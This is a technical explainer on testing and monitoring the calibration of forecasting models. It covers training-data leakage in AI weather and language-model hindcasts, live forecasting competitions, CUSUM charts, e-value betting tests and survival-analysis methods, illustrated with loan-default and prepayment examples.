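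*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) applied both tests to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the observed warming over time, and 14 were consistent once the comparison accounted for the actual forcing. James Hansen's 1988 projection showed too much warming mainly because its assumed levels of methane and refrigerant gases were too high. The 17 results are not independent, because all the projections concern one planet and many cover the same decades.

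A bank can run the same check on a frozen copy of its advisor. Suppose the advisor forecast a 2% default rate on the assumption that unemployment would be 5%, but unemployment reached 8% and 4% of borrowers defaulted. The auditor reruns the advisor with 8% unemployment. If it now forecasts about 4%, the error came from the unemployment assumption. The bank still set aside only half the reserves it needed, so the auditor should report the original forecast's error as well. The log should also list in advance which inputs the auditor may correct, so that a vendor can't pick an input to blame once the outcome is known.

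### When the model has already seen the outcomes

System 4 calculates the weather from physical equations. Its developers knew what happened in 1998 and may have adjusted the model accordingly, but the model contains no record of that year's weather. An AI weather model learns from such records, so a hindcast may test it on years it trained on.

The test dates often overlap heavily with the models' training data. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) runs three AI models from 772 start dates in the winters of 1979 to 2025. Of those dates, 648 fall in a period that all three models trained on, and only 58 fall after the training data for all three ends.

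In *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026) at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology tested AI models over two periods. The first had 456 start dates over 38 years but overlapped with the models' training data. The second had no overlap but only 60 start dates over two and a half years. GraphCast predicted the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that moves around the globe every one to two months, much worse relative to the other models in the second period. This may be a sign of leakage, meaning that the model had been exposed to information about the outcomes in training. But GraphCast also had a large bias in the winds it needed for this prediction, which could explain the result too, and the second period was too short to estimate and correct each model's usual bias. De Burgh-Day and colleagues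 judged two and a half years too short for firm conclusions.

Other evidence suggests that the effect can be small. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) found that two AI models' errors did not differ significantly between their training years and later years. That test used average errors, which are a poor measure of performance on rare events. Leakage is also likely to be a bigger problem for seasonal forecasts, because forty years of records contain tens of thousands of examples of how the weather changes in six hours but only forty winters.

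Developers can keep some years out of training for testing, but this leaves the model less to learn from. Forecasters at this range typically test on about twenty years, whereas Schloer and colleagues held out only five, 2007 to 2011. They point out that the test isn't strictly independent of the training data, because the model trained on years before and after the gap and could have learned about the climate trend from them.

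Testing a model on a different place or data source doesn't guarantee a clean test either. Aitken and colleagues note that a model trained on global data up to a given year has already been trained on every country for that period, and that rain gauges record the same storms as its training dataset. They accept only later years or real-time forecasts as fully clean tests. By the same reasoning, Spanish loans from 2008 aren't a clean test for a language model even if those loans weren't in its training data, because that data included text about the Spanish housing crash.

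Language models can also pick up outcomes from the questions and the search results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model given the test date of 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the tester already has an answer. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, had settled early in a way that gave away the answer. Testers can avoid this by using only questions whose answer would be known by the test date, whatever it turned out to be. An auditor who waits for a loan's full term before scoring it follows the same rule.

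Restricting a search engine to old pages doesn't reliably hide the outcome. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Financial databases can have a similar problem. Enron corrected several years of its earnings in 2002, after its collapse, and many databases no longer show the original figures. Testing a credit model on those records would include warning signs that lenders didn't see at the time.

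To measure how much leaked outcomes improve a score, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents were the same except that only one copy's included the outcomes. A single document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.128 on the fifth of questions that the copy trained without outcomes got most wrong, but only 0.010 on the easiest fifth. This is a problem for audits of rare disasters, which surprise forecasters and then get heavy news coverage. A hindcast of the 2008 crash, for example, is probably among the least trustworthy tests of an advisor.

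Zhang and Stadie also looked for leakage in commercial models. GPT-5.5's advantage in Brier score over archived live forecasts from two related models was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 training cutoff than just after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). That is a strong sign of leakage, although it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. A comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump that wasn't significant. They found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 or GPT-5.4 at their own cutoffs, but the smallest jump these tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues found that instructing models to ignore later events didn't remove the problem, and they recommend testing language models only on events after their cutoffs.

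### The AI Weather Quest

The cleanest test is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In August 2025, ECMWF began doing this in the AI Weather Quest, a public competition for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Every week, teams submit forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall around the world. For each place, they give the probability that the week's value will fall in each fifth of the values seen there over the previous 20 years. The base-rate forecast is 20% for every fifth.

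ECMWF's *Evaluation System* sets out the scoring rule, and anyone can download the code. The ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for the four boundaries between the fifths, so a forecast that is off by one category gets a smaller penalty than one off by four. The skill score is the proportional improvement over the base rate. Suppose a team gives the five categories 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, from coldest to warmest. If the week falls in the warmest fifth, the team scores 0.765, the base rate scores 1.2, and the skill score is 0.36. If it falls in the coldest fifth, the skill score is −0.47. To appear in the seasonal rankings, a team must submit forecasts from the same model every week for 13 weeks, so it can't skip difficult weeks or switch to a better model halfway through.

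More than 45 teams from over 20 countries took part in the first year, according to ECMWF. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five models beat the base rate at both lead times in the first season, from September to November 2025, and only seven in the second. MicroDuet led both seasons. It uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and it significantly outperformed the uncorrected forecasts for all three variables. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), which describes MicroDuet, reports that it also beat the physics models of six government agencies in the first season. The best model that used AI alone had a clear advantage over ECMWF's physics model only for rainfall.

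The competition also provides a check on hindcasts. In the held-out years, Schloer and colleagues found that their AI model was about as good as ECMWF's physics model. In 29 weeks of live forecasts, a closely related version again performed about as well as the physics model, with a slightly higher average score. This makes leakage a less likely explanation for the hindcast result, though six months is a short test. On December 4, 2026, ECMWF announced in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) that the main version was now making experimental forecasts in real time.

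The number of models in the competition that beat the base rate rose during the year, and ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes much of the rise to new models. Talib and colleagues took the early results as a sign that teams were improving their systems, but the number beating the base rate stayed fairly stable among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks. Scores were also especially high during an El Niño–type event and several heatwaves, when the weather may have been easier to predict. An auditor who tracks a market of AI advisors should follow a fixed group over time, since the average can improve when new advisors join or bad ones leave, even if no advisor gets better.

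The Quest's score doesn't separate calibration from discrimination, and events with a 20% base rate reveal little about extremes. ECMWF organizes the competition and also enters its own models, so the public scoring code is important.

FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, is a similar live test for language models. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat the best AI systems by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Leakage from training can't explain that result, because nobody knew the answers when the AI systems made their forecasts.

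A vendor may not want competitors to see its forecasts in real time. Aitken and colleagues suggest that the vendor give the forecasts to an independent third party or publish a hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file. The hash doesn't reveal the forecasts, but if the vendor changes even one probability before releasing the file, the file will no longer match the hash.

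## Testing repeatedly as outcomes arrive

The tests so far assume that the auditor looks once, on a date fixed in advance, but a lender whose advisor starts to fail in January will want to know before December. Suppose an auditor of loans with 10 expected defaults a year applies the usual 5% test to the running total at the end of every month. The limit is 4 defaults by the end of January, 10 by the end of June and 16 by the end of December. A calibrated advisor has a 4.9% chance of reaching the December limit, but about a 12% chance of reaching at least one of the twelve monthly limits.

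The false-alarm rate rises with the number of looks. Ebrahim found that it reached 21% after ten looks at the 5% level. Testing each month's data separately raises it even more. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated three years of monthly 95% confidence intervals for the calibration slope. All 36 intervals contained the true slope in only 14% to 18% of runs, close to the 16% that 0.95³⁶ implies. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a false alarm is certain eventually if the checks never stop.

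The simplest fix is to divide the 5% among the looks. Ten looks at 0.5% each brought Ebrahim's false-alarm rate down to 3%. In the loan example, twelve looks at about 0.4% each raise the December limit from 16 defaults to 20. But the auditor has to choose the number of looks in advance and can't add a thirteenth after hearing worrying news.

### Cumulative sum charts

Factories have used the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart since the 1950s to notice when a process goes wrong, and hospitals use a version that allows for each patient's risk. An auditor can apply it to an advisor in four steps:

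1. Choose the error to catch, expressed as a multiple *R* of the stated odds. For a doubling, *R* is 2.
2. Score each case when its outcome is known. If the stated risk is *p*, the score is ln(*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)) for an event and ln(1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)) for a non-event.
3. Add the score to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a limit chosen in advance.

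With a stated risk of 0.1% and *R* = 2, a default adds 0.69 and a repayment subtracts 0.001, so it takes about 690 repayments to cancel one default. Here are six months of results for a lender with 833 loans a month, or 0.83 expected defaults:

| Month | Defaults | Score for the month | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.83 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.41 |
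| 5 | 3 | +1.25 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 2 | +0.55 | 2.21 |

If the limit is 2, the chart raises an alarm in month 6. The single-look test would not have rejected, because its limit is 10 defaults and there were 9, against 5 expected. The two results differ because the chart resets. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the reset keeps a run of good results from hiding a later deterioration.

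Because of the reset, every CUSUM chart also eventually gives a false alarm, and the auditor chooses how often by setting the limit. In the loan example, a limit of 2 gives a false alarm about every two years and catches a doubled risk after about four months on average. A limit of 3 gives a false alarm about every seven years but takes seven months on average to catch the doubled risk.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, measured the same trade-off for a rare outcome at a hospital in Bristol. They monitored low Apgar scores, which indicate that a newborn is in poor condition, and set the chart to detect a 50% increase in the odds:

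| Mothers | Usual rate | Limit | Births per false alarm | Births to detect the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First birth | 0.60% | 1.0 | 1,730 | 710 |
| First birth | 0.60% | 1.5 | 4,420 | 1,300 |
| Later births | 0.29% | 1.0 | 3,500 | 1,460 |
| Later births | 0.29% | 1.5 | 9,390 | 2,710 |

The lower-risk group needs about twice as many births, but the number of expected events is almost the same in both groups. With a limit of 1.0, a false alarm comes after about 10 expected events on average, so a lender that expects 10 defaults a year would get about one false alarm a year.

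Sibanda and Sibanda chose the lower limit and ran the chart on records from 2005. For first births, it raised alarms at the 755th birth, after 7 low scores, and at the 1,387th, after 6 more. The first alarm alone is weak evidence, since an unchanged ward would have roughly a one-in-three chance of an alarm by then. But the charts for both groups raised two alarms, and the hospital had 27 low scores that year, about ten more than expected.

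The right limit also depends on which cases arrive. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found fewer false alarms when the average risk was higher. A lender that starts accepting different borrowers may therefore need a new limit even if its advisor is still calibrated.

### Betting against the advisor

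A newer approach sets a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the advisor on every loan, at odds that are fair if the stated risks are correct. The advisor states 0.1%, and the gambler thinks the true risk is 0.2%. For each dollar staked, the bet returns 0.002/0.001, or $2, if the borrower defaults, and 0.998/0.999, or slightly less than $1, if the borrower repays. If the advisor is right, the average return is

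0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 1

so the gambler gains nothing on average. The return on each dollar is an e-value, which *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) defines as a result that can't be negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The gambler stakes everything on each new loan, so the e-values multiply.

If the advisor is calibrated, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler planning to stop at $20 would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This is Ville's inequality. It holds however often the auditor looks, so the auditor can check the product every day and reject calibration as soon as it reaches 20.

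After a year with 10 expected defaults and *k* actual ones, the product is almost exactly 2ᵏ*e*⁻¹⁰:

| Defaults in the year | 10 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.05 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 23.8 | 47.6 |

The single year-end test rejects at 16 defaults. At that count the product is only about 3, and it takes 19 defaults to pass 20. If the true risk is double the stated risk, the single test detects this 84% of the time, while the product passes 20 at some point in the year a little over 70% of the time. But with the product, the auditor gets a result within about seven months in half of all cases, and can keep testing into the next year without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

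The logarithm of the product is the CUSUM score without the reset. Without the reset, the false-alarm rate stays below 5% however long the test runs, but the product is slow to respond to a late change. Suppose the advisor is calibrated for three years, with 30 defaults against 30 expected. The product falls to about 0.0001. If the risk then doubles, the product grows about 48-fold in a typical year, so it takes more than three years to reach 20. A CUSUM chart with a limit of 3 would raise an alarm in about seven months.

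One compromise is to divide the original dollar among bets that start at different times. If the bet that starts in year *t* gets 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) of the money, the shares add up to 1, so the 5% guarantee still holds. The bet for year four then starts with 5 cents and has to grow 400-fold to reach $20, which typically takes about a year and a half.

### Choosing the bet

The gambler also has to choose which alternative to the stated risk to bet on. A bet that the true risk is double the stated one loses money over time unless the true risk is at least 1.44 times the stated one, so it would probably never detect a true risk of 1.25 times the stated one. A bet on exactly 1.25 would detect it, but typically needs about 104 expected defaults to grow past 20 times the starting stake. For the lender with 15 expected defaults a year and a tolerance of 1.25, that takes about seven years, which is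 similar to the single-look test.

An auditor who doesn't know the size of the error can bet on a mixture of several alternatives. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) recommends mixtures because they are less sensitive to a wrong choice of alternative. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* combines e-values with isotonic regression, and an ideal version of its test can detect almost any kind of miscalibration.

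The auditor can also use bets to produce an interval, by running a separate bet against every possible ratio of true to stated risk and keeping the ratios whose bets have never reached 20. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the result, called a confidence sequence. With at least 95% probability, it contains the true ratio at every look. For 16 defaults against 10 expected, spreading the bets according to the weak prior (*a* = 1) used earlier gives a range from 0.67 to 3.1. The ordinary interval, which is valid for a single look, runs from 0.91 to 2.60. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) constructs similar intervals for event rates that change over time, using only the event times.

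The threshold of 20 is slightly too strict. In the loan example, each default at most doubles the product, so the gambler who stops on passing $20 has at most $40. Since the average must be $1, the true chance of a false alarm is between 2.5% and 5%. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) develops sharper thresholds that recover some of the lost power.

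None of this protects against defaults that share a cause. If borrowers default in groups of ten, the defaults in a single group multiply the product by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The auditor would have to bet on each group as a whole, which requires a probability for the group.

### How much power continuous testing costs

Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated this cost exactly for a test that US health authorities use to monitor vaccines. After *c* events with *μ* expected, the test statistic is

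*μ* − *c* + *c* ln(*c*/*μ*)

and the test raises an alarm if this passes a limit while *c* is above *μ*. The statistic takes the size of the excess from the data, so the auditor doesn't have to bet on a particular ratio. Unlike the running product, the test stops when the number of expected events reaches a total chosen in advance. The table compares its chance of catching a doubled risk with that of the single test:

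| Expected events in total | Single test at the end | Continuous test | Continuous test, no alarm before 3 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 21% | 26% | 32% |
| 5 | 54% | 45% | 51% |
| 10 | 84% | 69% | 73% |
| 20 | 97% | 92% | 94% |

With 10 expected events, the continuous test misses more doubled risks, but when it raises an alarm, it does so after 4.1 expected events on average, or about five months for the lender. Waiting until at least the third event to raise an alarm improves the test, because giving up alarms based on one or two early events lets the auditor use a lower limit afterwards. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of 3 to 6 events.

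The continuous test does better than the single test when only 1 or 2 events are expected, because counts are whole numbers and the single test can therefore have only certain false alarm rates. With 1 expected event, a limit of 3 puts the single test's rate above the 5% target, and a limit of 4 lowers it to 1.9%. The continuous test also uses the timing of the events, so its false alarm rate can be much closer to 5%. Even so, it misses a doubled risk about four times out of five.

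### Recent methods for monitoring calibration

Several methods for monitoring AI models in use have appeared in the past 14 months. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) extends the hospital CUSUM chart so that it can test for stated probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough, as well as ones that are too high or too low. The chart needs only the probabilities and outcomes, so an auditor can use it without access to the model.

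The chart also handles changing cases by recalculating its limit at each step. It simulates thousands of sets of outcomes from the current stated probabilities, updates the sum for each, and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of the simulated sums exceeds it. Franck and colleagues set that share at 0.5%, which should give a false alarm about every 200 steps. In their simulations, an alarm came after an average of 205 to 234 steps for calibrated forecasts and 14 to 43 for miscalibrated ones.

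They then tested the chart on a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They trained the network without any images of birds or planes, then recalibrated it. Birds and planes began to appear at image 3,501, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. But half of the images from then on showed birds or planes, and a new kind of case would often arrive more gradually. Charts designed to detect understated risks or overly extreme probabilities detected the change, while charts designed to detect the opposite errors didn't.

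The simulated probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so events were common. With one case per step, the chart detected a doubling of the odds after 37 cases on average, which would include about 20 events. A set of 37 loans, each with a 0.1% risk, would almost never include an event.

Farran's PITMonitor (March 2026) uses e-values to look for a change in calibration. It records where each outcome falls within the model's forecast range, much like the severity check for extreme losses, and ranks that position among all the earlier ones. If calibration hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely. If new ranks keep clustering where recent ones did, that is evidence of a change, and the e-value grows. PITMonitor combines the evidence from all possible starting times, weighted in the proportions described above.

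Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams of data, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it:

| Change | Share detected | Average delay, PITMonitor | Average delay, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all cases | 96.2% | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Gradual, affecting all cases | 96.2% | 189 cases | 27 cases |
| Starting in some cases and spreading | 96.2% | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

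The second column is for PITMonitor, which gave a false alarm in the other 3.8% of streams. ADWIN, an older change detector, was faster, detected 99.1% of changes, and gave false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. But its false alarms can accumulate without limit in a longer stream, while PITMonitor's false alarm rate stays below 5%. Four other detectors gave false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams, but Farran ran them with their default settings, and tuning might have helped.

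PITMonitor tests whether calibration has changed, so an advisor that has always understated the risk by half will pass. An advisor whose calibration improves can trigger an alarm. It also detects changes poorly after a long stable period. It is better suited to forecasts of quantities, such as the size of a loss, than to forecasts of rare yes-or-no events, where nearly every outcome is the same.

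Ebrahim's grouped test, from August 2026, can also monitor a deployed model. The auditor fixes the boundaries of, say, ten risk groups in advance and updates four numbers for each: the number of cases, the observed events, the expected events and the variance of the event count. The test uses only those 40 numbers, so the auditor can repeat it without keeping every patient's record. In simulations, its false-alarm rate was 4.7% after 10,000 patients and 5.4% after 100,000. It also detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients.

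Those false-alarm rates are for a single test, so an auditor who tests repeatedly still has to divide the 5% among the tests. The figures also accumulate from the day of deployment, so years of good results can hide a recent problem. Ebrahim suggests restarting them every month or quarter to follow drift, but each restart discards events that an auditor of rare outcomes needs.

### Separating how many loans prepay from which ones

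When mortgage rates fall, many homeowners refinance and repay their old loans early. A model that predicts prepayment will then underestimate how many do so. The lender can correct the overall level if the model still ranks borrowers accurately by how likely they are to prepay, but needs to review the model if that ranking has become inaccurate. Xu's study, from November 2026, distinguishes these two problems.

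Xu's method uses only which loans prepaid, given how many did. Suppose two loans have predicted prepayment odds of 0.02 and 0.01, and exactly one prepays. The chance that it was the first is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01), or two thirds. If falling interest rates triple both loans' odds, the chance is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.03), which is still two thirds. But if the calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.5, so that the loans' odds are closer together than the model predicts, the chance drops to 59%. Which loan prepaid is therefore evidence about the slope, regardless of the overall level of the odds. With thousands of loans the calculation is longer, but the level cancels in the same way.

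This also deals with one kind of shared cause. A recession that multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same amount changes the number of defaults but not the chance, given that number, that any particular loan is among them. The method doesn't help if the recession hits one employer or region harder than others.

The data came from Freddie Mac, a company that buys American mortgages from lenders. They covered 1.3 million loans issued from 1999 to 2024, or 69.3 million loan-months. Up to the end of 2015, 1.5% of loans prepaid each month. Xu trained one model that relearned every January from the previous ten years, froze copies of it in various years, and added a simpler logistic model. Each month, three monitors checked a sample of 20,000 loans:

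- The level monitor looked for odds of prepayment more than about 10% above or below the stated odds.
- The slope monitor multiplied monthly e-values to test whether the slope had fallen below 0.646. The slope was 0.759 in 2001–2003, and Xu allowed for estimation error and a fall of 0.1.
- The change monitor started a new confidence sequence for the slope every month, and raised an alarm when no single slope fitted all of them.

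Xu used 2004 to 2015 to develop the analysis and held back 2016 to August 2025 for a final test. The first alarms in six of the eight runs were:

| Model | Monitoring starts | Level | Slope below 0.646 | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained yearly | January 2004 | January 2004 | none | up, January 2005 |
| Frozen in 2003 | January 2004 | January 2004 | none | down, March 2005 |
| Logistic | January 2004 | January 2004 | May 2007 | down, March 2006 |
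| Frozen in 2009 | January 2010 | January 2010 | none | down, August 2011 |
| Retrained yearly | January 2016 | January 2018 | none | up, August 2019 |
| Frozen in 2015 | January 2016 | January 2018 | none | down, April 2018 |

The level monitor raised an alarm in every run, and the slope monitor in only one. So the models' predictions of how many loans would prepay were often wrong, while their ability to identify which ones would stayed within the tolerance. The level alarms are imperfect evidence, because that monitor assumes a slope of 1 and the fitted slopes were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9.

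All the alarms for frozen models in the last column were downward, as expected for models that grow out of date. The yearly model's January 2005 alarm came in the month of its first retraining, so it is hard to tell whether the change in the model or in the market caused it. An auditor of a language model would have the same difficulty whenever the vendor released a new version. The August 2019 alarm is more doubtful because it was upward, but the average slope was lower afterwards (0.927) than before (0.954).

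The monitors also differ in how often they give false alarms. The slope monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever giving one. The change monitor guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 months apart on average, which is weak for a test that runs for ten years. In simulations where the slope stayed at 0.759, it did much better, with alarms in about 6% to 7% of the 12-year runs.

Lenders often track the AUROC every month instead. Xu used the real loans and the real number of prepayments to simulate how much the AUROC would vary if the slope never changed. This simulated variation accounted for 78% of the variation observed in the yearly model's AUROC up to 2015 and 70% afterwards, though both figures are very uncertain. A fall in one month's AUROC is therefore poor evidence that a model has deteriorated.

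Several of the study's results were disappointing. Xu had registered the hypotheses in advance, including one that the new method would detect a fall in the slope in at most half the time the best alternative took. When the simulated slope fell to 0.55, the new method took a median of 45 months, compared with 16 for a CUSUM chart of the scores. However, that chart also raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the level had risen, so it couldn't separate the two problems. Xu also hypothesized that the slope monitor would catch the model frozen in 2015, but it didn't. Xu chose the current version of the slope monitor as the main one after seeing the mortgage results, which makes its clean record less convincing. Knowing about slope problems also barely improved predictions of the model's error on the loans most likely to prepay.

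The method depends on having many events. Homeowners prepay for ordinary reasons, such as selling, moving or finding a cheaper loan, but they usually default only as a last resort. In Xu's sample of 20,000 loans, about 300 prepay in an average month. If each loan had a 0.1% yearly risk of default, fewer than two would default in an average month. Xu's slope monitor ignores any month with fewer than five events, so it would ignore nearly every month if it tracked defaults.

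### With a handful of events a year

The CUSUM chart and the running product can both use a single default as soon as its outcome counts, so they still work when events are rare. Here is how long they take if the advisor states half the true risk from the start, with a CUSUM limit of 3 and a bet on a doubled risk:

| Expected events a year | CUSUM, average delay | CUSUM, time between false alarms | Running product, typical time to pass 20 |
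|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 months | 7 years | 9 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 14 years | 19 months |
| 1 | 6 years | 70 years | 8 years |

The CUSUM chart is better for detecting when a well-calibrated advisor becomes miscalibrated. The running product is better if a false alarm would do serious harm, for instance by leading a regulator to withdraw the advisor. Kulldorff and Silva's test suits an audit with a fixed end date. The chart by Franck and colleagues adds limits that adjust to each borrower's risk, but only its versions for risks that are too high or too low are suitable with so few events. PITMonitor, the grouped test and Xu's method need far more events.

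The waiting times in the table start only when outcomes begin to arrive, which takes three years for three-year loans scored at the end of their term. With 5 expected defaults a year, the CUSUM chart would therefore detect a doubled risk a little over four years after the advisor began giving advice.

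## What can be checked before the outcomes are known

The blind period is the time between a piece of advice and the outcome that could test it. For a lender scoring its first three-year loans, it lasts three years. The auditor can run checks during this period, but every check depends on an assumption that only the outcomes can confirm.

The length of the blind period depends on how long the event takes to happen and how long people take to notice it. Card fraud has already happened when the advisor scores the payment, but the bank may not know until the cardholder complains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay on a real system, where the bank blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground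 Truth*, puts the wait for complete fraud data at 120 to 180 days in payment systems, and for loan defaults at 12 to 36 months. In medicine, the blind period runs from days for a death in hospital to ten years for some cardiovascular risks. Refused loans are a separate problem from delay, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have defaulted.

### Cases that haven't finished

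Suppose a lender makes 1,000 three-year loans at the start of each year from 2024 to 2026, and the advisor gives every loan a 6% risk of default over its term. At the end of 2026, the records show these defaults:

| Loans made in | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | not yet known |
| 2026 | 20 | not yet known | not yet known |

The advisor expected 180 defaults and 120 have happened, but 1,940 of the loans could still default, so the auditor can't yet conclude that it overstated the risk by half. Statisticians call such loans censored, meaning that they have not defaulted so far but their final outcomes are unknown. Counting them as repaid gives a default rate of 4%. Counting only the loans with known outcomes gives 11%, because of the bias toward early defaults described earlier.

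Scoring only the 2024 loans gives the correct rate, 6%, but ignores two thirds of the data. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each loan for as long as the auditor has observed it. The standard version, the Kaplan–Meier method, estimates the chance of getting through each year and multiplies the results:

| Year of the loan | Loans observed | Defaults | Share that got through |
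|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 60 | 98.0% |
| Second | 1,960 | 40 | 97.96% |
| Third | 960 | 20 | 97.92% |

The product is 94%, so the estimated default rate is 6% and the advisor is calibrated. The estimate is about as precise as one from 1,600 finished loans. If the advisor had also stated a risk for each year, the auditor could simply compare the 120 defaults with the number those risks predict by now.

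The method assumes that the newer loans will default in their second and third years at the same rates as the older ones did, which a recession in 2027 would make false. The auditor should also keep borrowers who repay early in the count, as borrowers who did not default. Treating them as censored overstates the default rate, because the method then assumes that they could still have defaulted. Suppose 20 of 1,000 borrowers default in the first year, 490 then repay early, and 10 of the remaining 490 default in the second year. The default rate is 3%, but censoring the early repayers gives 4%. The same problem arises in medicine when a patient dies of something other than the disease being studied.

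Fraud analysts can scale up early reports in a similar way. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) describes a fraud control system that makes predictions from partly complete records of chargebacks, the refunds a bank makes when a cardholder disputes a payment. If the bank usually blocks 30% of compromised cards within a day, 30 blocked cards suggest about 100 compromised cards in total. But if a new phone app raises that share to 40%, the bank will block 40 of the same 100 cards on the first day, and an analyst who still assumes 30% will estimate a total of 133. Early reports may also be unrepresentative, since customers notice some frauds much sooner than others.

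### Early signs that stand in for the outcome

An auditor can use missed payments to estimate how many loans will default, years before the defaults appear. Suppose the advisor gives each of 10,000 loans a 3% risk of default, and 500 borrowers miss a payment in the first six months. Among past borrowers, 40% of those who missed an early payment defaulted, as did 1% of the rest. The auditor can expect 200 + 95 = 295 defaults, close to the 300 that the advisor predicted.

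This works only if a missed payment is followed by default as often as it used to be. Suppose the lender starts sending payment reminders, and 200 borrowers who would have forgotten now pay on time. Only 300 miss a payment, so the auditor estimates 120 + 97 = 217 defaults and concludes that the advisor overstates the risk by almost 40%. But the reminders don't help borrowers who have run out of money, and about 295 borrowers will still default. The estimate could instead be too high if the lender offers help after the first missed payment, because fewer of those borrowers may go on to default.

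The auditor can measure how often missed payments lead to default only on loans that have finished. For three-year loans, even the newest measurement describes people who borrowed at least three years ago. The measurement may also be imprecise. If the 40% comes from 50 past cases, its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 55%, so even with the 500 missed payments, the auditor could expect anything from about 130 to 270 defaults.

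The link also has to be the same at every stated risk, or the auditor has to measure it separately for each level. Suppose 20% of missed payments lead to default among borrowers the advisor rates as safe, and 60% among those it rates as risky. An auditor who uses 40% for both groups will overestimate defaults among the safe borrowers and underestimate them among the risky ones, so a calibrated advisor's probabilities will look too extreme.

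Other stand-ins are less direct. Solozobov lists complaints, manual reviews and the rate at which staff override the advisor. These usually take days or weeks to respond and can also change because of a new policy or a staff shortage. Automatic fraud flags are faster, but criminals can learn to avoid them, which makes fraud appear to fall when it hasn't.

### Shifts in inputs and scores

Some checks need no outcomes of any kind. The simplest is to ask whether the advisor now sees different cases from the ones on which somebody last tested it. Banks usually measure this with the population stability index (PSI). The auditor divides an input, such as income, or the advisor's own scores into bands and compares each band's share of cases then (*e*) and now (*a*):

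PSI = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

The index is zero if no share has changed. If the shares in three bands go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, it is 0.06. If they go instead to 30%, 30% and 40%, it is 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.2 counts as a significant shift.

The population stability index (PSI) can stay low despite changes that matter for rare events. Suppose 0.5% of borrowers have a 10% risk of default and the rest have a 0.1% risk. If the risky group grows to 1.5% of borrowers, the expected number of defaults rises by two thirds, but the PSI is only 0.01.

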